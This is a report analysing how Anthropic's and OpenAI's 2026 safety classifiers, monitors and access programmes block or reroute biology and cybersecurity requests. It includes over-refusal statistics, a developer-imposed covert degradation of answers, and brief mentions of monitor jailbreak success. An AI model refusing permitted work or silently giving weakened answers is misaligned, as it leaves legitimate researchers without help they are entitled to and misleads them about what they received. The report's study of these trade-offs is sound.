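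### Why the published rates differ so much

On launch day Anthropic said that, in its early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had involved no fallback. Independent testers reported much higher rates, which the education company DeepLearning.AI collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on an index of ten tests, saw a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks.

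| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked or sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback, on any subject | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable outcomes | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because each has a different denominator. If 4% of all sessions concerned biology or cybersecurity and every one of them fell back, Anthropic's figure and Vals AI's would both be correct. The 8% and the 35% depend on how many science and security tasks the testers chose to include. An index with twice as many chemistry questions would probably have produced a higher rate from the same classifier. A biologist deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 would learn far more from the last figure than from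 the first.

The fallback rate also depends on whether it is counted by session or by request. If 1,000 sessions contain 20 requests each, and 40 of the sessions include a single fallback, the rate is 4% by session and 0.2% by request. The rate by request understates the problem for the user. According to Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back. Even then, the flagged question remains in the conversation and can trigger another fallback.

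Vals AI also published results that show how an average can hide the effect on one field. It scored Fable 5 once with the answers that Opus 4.8 gave to blocked questions, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions, because Opus 4.8 correctly answered that share in its place.

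Judging by the same two scores, Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for Fable 5 on exam questions. Anthropic's own apps switch to this weaker model automatically when the classifier flags a request, so a block can make little difference to an app user. Developers who reach Fable 5 through the API, the interface for other companies' software, get only a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves, so the same flag can leave a small software company's customers without an answer.

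Exam questions probably understate how much researchers lose when they are switched to a fallback model. Anthropic said at launch that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic was describing its own product and did not compare it with any particular alternative. But it also acknowledges in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that even Opus 5, the better of the two fallback models, is weaker at long research projects. Although a student who asks what an enzyme does may not notice the switch, a scientist who wants help with a month of work may lose most of what she paid for.

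### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous tester, tried to separate school questions from research questions, which none of these rates does. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Every prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and a script recorded whether the model answered or the system returned a policy error.

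The tester sorted the subjects into three groups before looking at the results. Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were included to detect blocks on content that nobody could consider dangerous. School biology, college chemistry and college medicine were harmless but close to the restricted area. The tester expected some blocks in virology and computer security.

| Subject | Tester's expectation | Blocked by Fable 5 | Rate |
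|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No blocks | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Philosophy | No blocks | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Econometrics | No blocks | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| High-school biology | Harmless but close | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| College chemistry | Harmless but close | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| College medicine | Harmless but close | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| Virology | Some blocks | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Computer security | Some blocks | 0 of 15 | 0% |
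| All | | 43 of 120 | 36% |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so neither the prompt nor the testing script can explain the blocks. The blocked questions included one on natural selection among giraffes, one on infrared spectroscopy and one on how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise.

The tester's most striking claim is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject. The data do not quite support it. Across the two subjects the classifier blocked 26 of 30 questions, and the four that got through were all virology. If the classifier treated both subjects alike, the chance that all four would come from virology is

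**C(15,4)/C(30,4) = 1,365/27,405 ≈ 0.05**

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. The result would have been just as striking if all four had come from school biology, so the chance of a split this uneven in either direction is about 0.10. This is the two-sided result of Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, and it misses the usual standard of 0.05. With 15 questions per subject, the true block rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 100% for school biology and from 45% to 92% for virology. Even these ranges assume a random sample, and the first 15 questions in a file are not one. Had the tester used 30 questions per subject and found the same proportions, the p-value would have been about 0.005.

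The launch classifier seems to have reacted mostly to the subject of a question. It blocked every school biology question and none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, a difference too large to be explained by chance. There is also no sign that it was more lenient with schoolwork than with virology. A question about giraffes doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so if the classifier could tell it apart from a dangerous question, no plausible weighing of missed harms against wrong blocks would justify refusing it.

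The classifier was probably working as intended, although the tester described the pattern as a "mis-fire". Anthropic had said that it meant to block almost all biology, and the classifier did so. If there was a fault, it was that Anthropic had made the rules too broad.

The overall block rate of 36% means very little because it depends on the mix of questions the tester chose. Four subjects (school biology, chemistry, medicine and virology) produced 43 blocks in 60 questions, or 72%, and the other four produced none in 60. If the four affected subjects made up 2% of a service's harmless traffic and the other four made up the rest, the same classifier would block about 1.4% of that traffic overall. The 36% also counts the 11 virology blocks as false positives, although the tester had expected blocks there. Without virology, the rate would be 32 of 105, or 30%.

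The result for computer security seems inconsistent with the near-total refusals that Vals AI reported for cybersecurity, most likely because the two sets of questions differ. MMLU tests textbook knowledge of security, while Anthropic designed its cyber classifier to stop offensive work such as writing exploits. If so, Anthropic restricted cybersecurity requests based on what the user wanted to do, but biology requests based on their topic.

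The probe has other limits. It covers only one configuration at the time of testing, and the tester warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. It also used a route in which blocked questions, even about giraffes, returned an error about an apparent violation of Anthropic's usage policy instead of a fallback answer. The tester added that one such error could halt a larger automated job. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) also reported complaints from users whose sessions had stopped mid-task.

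### Limits that users could not see

The tester could count the blocks because Fable 5 displayed them. At launch, the model also had a restriction that users could not see, which limited its help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. When the system detected such a request, Anthropic had Fable 5 give a weaker answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

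AI researchers found the passage within hours and protested. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried for people who develop AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. By the next day Anthropic had apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible.

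The 0.03% figure has the same weakness as the figure of under 5% for sessions. It is a share of all traffic, and nearly all the affected requests presumably came from the few people who build large models. For those people, the hidden version was worse than a block. A biologist who sees a fallback notice can rephrase her question, complain or use another company's model, but an engineer who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for days. If he notices a problem, he will probably blame the model or himself. Outside testers could not have measured the false positive rate either, because a wrongly weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one.

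Anthropic had a reason to hide the safeguards. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company's developer account warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. This is plausible, since attackers can learn from each visible block which wording to avoid. The change therefore shifted some of the burden from users who would have unknowingly received weakened answers to users whose harmless requests are now openly blocked. Visible safeguards are still better, because users can contest a block only if they know about it.

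The restriction remains in place in its visible form. Anthropic says it covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and low-level programming for certain unusual chips.

### The August retuning

In early August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks the company had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It had then prepared new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work.

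A developer can reduce wrong blocks by raising the score cutoff or by building a more accurate classifier. Anthropic says the August change both moved the boundary and made the classifier better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. If the 85% came mostly from better accuracy, the public gave up little protection. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" flags dangerous content, but without a false negative rate, outsiders can't judge how much protection was lost.

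The 85% average also doesn't show which users benefited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch came from everyday questions and 10 from professional research. If the everyday fallbacks drop to 5 and the professional ones stay at 10, the total falls by 85%. Everyday users then see about 94% fewer fallbacks, while researchers see no change and their share of all fallbacks rises from 10% to 67%. The real proportions may differ, but everyday users would still benefit more than researchers, because Anthropic chose to keep blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. It said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

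The improvement took effect on August 6 in Anthropic's apps and on its developer platform, but customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait. For a time, two schools could send the same biology question to the same model and get different results because they had bought access from different companies. The improvement probably also helped some products more than others, since an app that gets many questions about symptoms has more mistaken blocks to remove than a tool for laboratories.

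Some blocks may still surprise people who never asked about restricted topics, because the classifier checks everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A doctor who attaches a toxicology paper and asks only for help with its grammar could trigger a fallback.

Outsiders could easily check the retuning by repeating the 120-question test, because the tester published the questions and the code. If the August classifier works as Anthropic describes, it should now allow the giraffe question and most of the other school biology questions, but it may block some virology questions.

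The restrictions on professionals have since extended to another model, Opus 5.5. Its predecessor, Opus 5, has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 of the kind of research that could pose a serious risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and has biology classifiers similar to those of Fable 5. When they flag a request, Opus 5 answers it. A virologist without special access therefore gets Opus 5 for her dual-use questions whether she pays for Opus 5.5 or for Fable 5.1, the current version of Fable. If Anthropic keeps this arrangement, she will fall further behind colleagues in other fields with each better model it releases.

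### Verification for life scientists

Anthropic offers these users trusted access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Organisations that do legitimate life sciences research can use Anthropic's most capable models, with more permissive biology safeguards, for their internal research and development. Checking who the customer is helps because a vaccine developer and an attacker may send the same request, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

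The access programme came much later than the block. At the June launch, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a biology programme in the coming weeks. In August, *Claude accelerates protein design* reported Anthropic's results with Mythos and Opus models and noted that the company's most capable model still blocked life-science research tasks. On September 1, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Anthropic had set up an access programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment soon. Organisations can now apply, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest Mythos model as available to vetted organisations.

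For at least twelve weeks, most professional biologists could not use the model's full abilities in their field, although Anthropic's own scientists could. A US export-control order in June also disrupted access to the models, so the biology safeguards were not the only obstacle. Still, the delay weakens the case for the launch decision, because a broad classifier with a working exemption for verified scientists would have burdened far fewer legitimate researchers.

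The programme admits organisations, so a university or a drug company can apply, but a retired virologist or a student with her own project may have no organisation to apply through. Some of this exclusion is hard to avoid, because Anthropic can hold an organisation responsible for misuse. But the harmless users the programme leaves out would remain blocked even if every classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

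### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks. When a classifier stops a request before the model produces any output, the customer pays if the reason was biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one) or frontier AI development, but not if it was cybersecurity. If another model then answers, Anthropic charges separately for that answer and credits the customer for part of the extra cost of switching.

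Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), so a request with 100,000 tokens of attached papers costs one dollar. A toxicologist pays that dollar even if the biology safeguards block the request before the model produces any output, whereas a security tester pays nothing for an equally long request that the cyber classifier blocks at the same stage.

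Anthropic gives two reasons for the charge. The first is that it is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, in which someone sends many requests to find one that gets through. The second is that, as of September 2026, the company says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. The first reason makes sense, since attackers need many attempts and most honest users don't. But it would apply equally to cybersecurity, so the different treatment of the two fields depends on the second reason.

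The meaning of the second reason depends on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. Anthropic used the term in its August announcement for content that the classifier flags even though it is outside the scope of the classifier's rules. Dual-use virology is inside that scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless request about it counts as a correct decision and does not raise the false positive rate. A company could lower the rate further by writing broader rules. If a false positive is instead any harmless request that the classifier blocks, the researcher's request is one, and the rate among professional biologists could be very high.

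If Anthropic divides wrong biology blocks by all harmless traffic, the rate will be low for the same reason as in the invented example of the biology classifier. To justify the charge, the company would need a low rate among harmless biology requests, including professional ones. Otherwise, Anthropic is charging legitimate biologists for blocks it does not count as mistakes.

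## OpenAI's cyber thresholds and their effect on security professionals

People who defend computer systems do much of the same work as attackers. They search software for security flaws, write code that exploits those flaws to prove they are real, and take malicious programs apart. A model that is good at this work helps both sides, and the wording of a request often doesn't reveal which side sent it. OpenAI has responded by asking security professionals to prove who they are. It began with a model released in February 2026, and in September it set stricter conditions for a model it judged more dangerous.

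### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model meets the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities (security flaws) that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can devise new kinds of attack on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

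Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

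### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyber incidents that caused severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI tested each skill with one benchmark.

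| Evaluation | Task | How OpenAI counted success | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Professional-level hacking puzzles | A solution within 12 attempts | Same level as its predecessor | Same level |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications without seeing their code | Average success of a single attempt | 90% | 87% |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks on a simulated network | At least one success in 16 attempts | 80% of scenarios | 53% of scenarios |

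OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, but the text of the system card does not state the pass marks. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on operational consistency, the skill it associates with CVE-Bench. If it was referring to the CVE-Bench score, the pass mark was above GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% and no higher than GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts per model, so the two models were about three successes apart, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

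The Cyber Range scores depend heavily on which scenarios OpenAI includes. At the previous release, VentureBeat reported scores of 72.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 81.8% for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI then added four scenarios that neither model could solve, and their scores fell to 53.3% and 60%. GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% is therefore a better result than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's original 81.8%, because it solved 10 of the 11 earlier scenarios and two of the new ones. If a company adds harder scenarios but keeps the same percentage as its pass mark, it raises its threshold.

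A model also passes a scenario if it succeeds in just one of 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that the hacking puzzles follow prepared routes, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder. It therefore considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its runs on simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a harder benchmark that requires planning over many stages.

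OpenAI called its decision precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Anthropic treats its threshold for known biological weapons the same way. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi praised the decision but accused OpenAI of not being as cautious in its own use of the model. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards for any internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI had already called this wording ambiguous and said it meant only models that can also work autonomously for long periods. The objection is still a good one, because OpenAI had also admitted that it had no robust test for that ability and so could not rule it out.

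### Flagging a request and flagging an account

Once OpenAI had treated the model as High, it had to decide which requests to block. It sorts cyber requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use (such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning) and harmful actions (such as stealing data). A fast classifier first flags anything about cybersecurity. A slower model then checks whether the flagged content falls into either of the last two categories, which are restricted.

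OpenAI tested the slower model on deliberately difficult cases. It caught 77.8% of the restricted prompts and 88.8% of the restricted answers. However, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were restricted, so it wrongly flagged about three answers for every one it flagged correctly. Everyday traffic contains many easier cases, so these figures are not the error rates that users experience. They also omit the safeguard's effect on penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems. These testers may need high-risk help every day, but OpenAI counts flags on those requests as correct.

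According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, much as Fable 5 falls back to a weaker Claude model. It could also reroute the whole account rather than only the flagged request, in which case the user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI tracks each account's risk over time, using strikes and expert reviews. In its early documentation, it said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

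A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether OpenAI reroutes single requests or whole accounts. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 requests from an ordinary programmer and 1 in 100 from a security professional, and each sends 1,000 requests a month. If OpenAI reroutes only the flagged requests, the programmer gets about one weaker answer a month and the professional about ten. If three flags are enough to reroute an account, and flags occur independently, the programmer has an 8% chance of losing access to the model that month and the professional a 99.7% chance. Waiting for several flags protects people who set off the monitor by accident, but it does little for someone whose normal work sets it off every few days.

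OpenAI still has a reason to watch accounts, because an attacker can split a large operation into steps that each look harmless, and a check on single requests will miss the pattern. OpenAI concluded from its own threat modelling that serious cyber risk is best judged by whole campaigns rather than single actions. This supports investigating an account after repeated flags, but it is a less convincing reason to downgrade the account before anyone has investigated.

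Some users thought that OpenAI had wrongly flagged them in February 2026. In a Hacker News thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user noticed that the model had become slower and worse, switched on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered a request on February 12. According to a later comment, the problem returned even though the user had completed verification. The log shows that the model was switched, but not whether the check that caused the switch was faulty. When OpenAI first documented the rerouting, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, so other users had to detect it themselves.

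*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects further complaints, including one from April about a user who had been tidying up an interface and had asked nothing about security. These reports show that mistakes happen, but not how often. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that it might flag work unrelated to security. It expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number of accounts. As with Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, a small share of all traffic could still be a large share of the traffic from one profession.

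OpenAI can still restrict whole accounts. Its *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers who use its most capable cyber models through the API that the company may temporarily limit their access while it reviews suspicious activity. A company that serves many customers through one account can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against that customer alone. Without the identifier, one customer's behaviour could presumably interrupt the service for the rest.

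### How Astra became Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI faced a similar decision at the higher level. On August 7 it announced that preliminary test results for its unreleased model Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. At this stage the uncertainty mainly affected OpenAI itself, since outside customers did not have the model. On August 18 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

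On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

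This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in February, because Astra defeated real, well-defended software. It is less clear whether Astra meets the exact definition, which requires "many" critical systems and no human intervention. The published examples come from browsers and an operating system, and experts led some of the assessments, so OpenAI still had to judge that the results would generalise. Given what the model had done, I would be more worried by a developer that waited for more examples.

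The designation led to a much narrower release for security work. OpenAI restricted what it calls "advanced cybersecurity workflows" to a small group of alpha testers, which Fortune (2026) describes as a handful of partners. Other users were to get Astra with stronger refusals. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure measures protection against misuse, not how often Astra refuses requests from defenders.

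OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This may be sensible, but it means two people can send Astra the same question and get different answers because of their accounts' histories. Past flags may count towards the risk assessment, though this is an inference. If they do, a professional whose legitimate work has often set off the monitor would face stricter limits than a newcomer.

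OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and could interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

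### What each level of access unlocks and requires

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. It has since added more permissive models and more conditions to the programme, which is now called Daybreak and has a Blue level and a Red level.

| Level | What it unlocks | What OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026 | High-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing | An identity check for individuals, or a request through an OpenAI representative for companies |
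| GPT-5.5-Cyber, limited preview | Specialised work, such as confirming in a controlled environment that a flaw can be exploited | Responsibility for securing critical infrastructure, stronger verification and an approved scope of use |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra | For individuals, a paid plan, extra account security, a hardware key and an identity check |
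| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Approval for Red, plus separate approval of the organisation for the stronger GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* illustrates the first two rows. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, the default GPT-5.5 refused, while the same model with trusted access wrote one. When the user then asked to test the attack on a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only defensive help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for such a test and tried it on a deliberately vulnerable local service. OpenAI says it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and mainly trained it to refuse less, so a professional who moves up a level here gains permission to use an ability the model already had.

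According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, several groups can't qualify as individuals. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18. A passkey on a phone doesn't count as a hardware key. Employees with enterprise accounts can't turn on the required account security, and have to wait for their employer to apply through a separate process.

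Other difficulties are likely but not documented. The help page refers to Red "organizations" and individual Blue accounts, which suggests that an independent researcher can't get beyond Blue. Pseudonymous researchers may not want to show identity documents, and people in poorer countries may find the paid plan and the key expensive. A small firm without an OpenAI representative may find the company route harder than a bank would. Without approval rates by country and type of applicant, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people these obstacles exclude.

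Security professionals can have as much trouble keeping access as getting it. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but required the affected users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. These users had already qualified, so OpenAI could have restored their access and checked them again afterwards.

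### Does verification reduce friction?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues for verifying users because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a defender or an attacker. Restrictions based on the request alone, it says, have therefore always got in the way of honest work.

The cutoff formula shows when verification helps. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 requests for help with penetration testing, and 20 of them are harmful. If the company considers a missed harm 99 times as bad as a wrong block, its cutoff is 1%, so it blocks all the requests because 2% are harmful. If verified professionals sent 700 of the harmless requests, the company can let those through and keep blocking the other 300, which leaves nobody worse off than before.

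Verification can hurt the people who remain unverified if the harms are weighed differently. Suppose a missed harm is only 40 times as bad as a wrong block. The cutoff is then about 2.4%, and the company should allow all 1,000 requests, because only 2% are harmful. Once the verified professionals' requests are removed, the remaining 300 include all 20 harmful ones, or 6.7%, so the company should block all 300. The public gains protection, but the senders of 280 harmless requests lose help they had before, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

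In February OpenAI's arrangement was closer to the favourable case. Logged-in users could use the model's cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring, and only those who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity. OpenAI also promised $10 million in API credits for defenders. For a full-time penetration tester, one identity check is well worth doing to get far fewer refusals. It is less worthwhile for a web developer who is wrongly flagged a few times a year, and approval doesn't remove every block.

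In return, users get real but incomplete protection. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers working for OpenAI spent 1,375 hours trying to get around the slower monitor and found six methods that worked on all six test requests. The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a method that succeeded on 77.8% of the prohibited requests it tested, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI replies that anyone who gets past the monitor still risks detection and a ban. That should deter some attackers, but the monitor probably stops honest researchers who can't get verified more reliably than it stops determined criminals, because those researchers are unlikely to try a jailbreak.

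Astra weakens OpenAI's case further because verification does not reduce defenders' friction on that model. On September 1 the company said that defenders would get access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities through Daybreak Blue after the alpha test. According to its help page, Astra still has its standard safeguards under Blue, and OpenAI is working to change this. An individual who pays for a plan, buys a key and passes the identity check gets the same refusals from Astra as someone who did none of these things. There is a safety argument for this restriction, since OpenAI admits that some bad actors may pass verification, and a mistake with a Critical model could do more damage. But accepting that argument means keeping Astra's strongest abilities from most defenders.

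OpenAI also has a commercial interest in where it draws these lines. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. This gives the company good reason to remove obstacles for paying organisations, and much less reason to spend money on vetting volunteers who look for flaws in open-source software. It has, however, offered its security tools free to selected open-source projects.

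## Access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models by organisation and nationality

OpenAI lets security professionals apply for more permissive models. Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and chose which organisations could use it. Anthropic set no nationality requirement, but every outside launch partner it named was American. Two months later the US government barred foreign nationals from two newer models in the same family, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Americans also lost access, although the government's rule applied only to foreign nationals.

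### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld the model because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such models widely. It gave no numerical capability threshold for the decision.

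The safeguard was a restricted release called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations. The only published criterion for them was that they "build or maintain critical software infrastructure".

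On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries and partly clarified the criteria for access. Each organisation's code had to be important enough that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

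JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named. A Reuters story of April 21, which CNA published as *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, reported that Bank of America had also taken part from the start and that other US banks had since gained access. Reuters' sources expected European banks to get access within days or weeks, and one said Anthropic was planning access for British banks too.

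It is unclear when, or whether, that happened. Anthropic did not name the 150 organisations it added in June or their countries. In August, *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, described European banks as still lacking access in practice. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by September 10, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June, but that did not give British banks a tool for defending their own systems.

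### The case for a short list

A small release gives defenders time to confirm new software flaws, report them, write fixes and get people to install them, whereas attackers can use a flaw immediately. By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

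Each additional organisation also adds a chance that the model reaches the wrong people. Suppose each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking access (an invented figure). With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. With 200, it is about 63%. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos through private channels soon after the launch.

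Organisations outside the programme still benefit from it. When Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, a bank in Frankfurt that runs their software can install the fix without using Mythos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, patched 271 flaws after a single evaluation with the model.

This is a good argument for a short list, but it doesn't show which organisations should be on it. In the leak example, replacing an American bank with an equally secure European one would not change the risk.

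### What European officials objected to

Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, objected to the choice of organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent misuse, but also wanted "all relevant institutions" to have access so that competition would not suffer. He suggested that the model should not be reserved for a select group of big American companies.

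Nagel's argument is strongest for software that a bank writes itself. Repairs to Windows reach every bank that uses Windows, but nobody else will search a German bank's own payment system for flaws. An American bank with Mythos could search its equivalent system months before the German bank could. Anthropic also promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. If it divided the full amount evenly among the 50 or so initial partners, each would receive about $2 million in credits that its competitors did not get.

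Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem in Brussels on May 4 and complained that no European government had access to Mythos. According to The Next Web, the collective signal from the meeting was that European supervisors expected equivalent treatment. Supervisors feared that banks could not realistically test their defences against a tool that attackers might eventually obtain. On July 7 the European Central Bank nevertheless told about 110 banks to submit plans against AI-driven cyber threats by the end of October, and according to Realtid it did not accept lack of access as an excuse.

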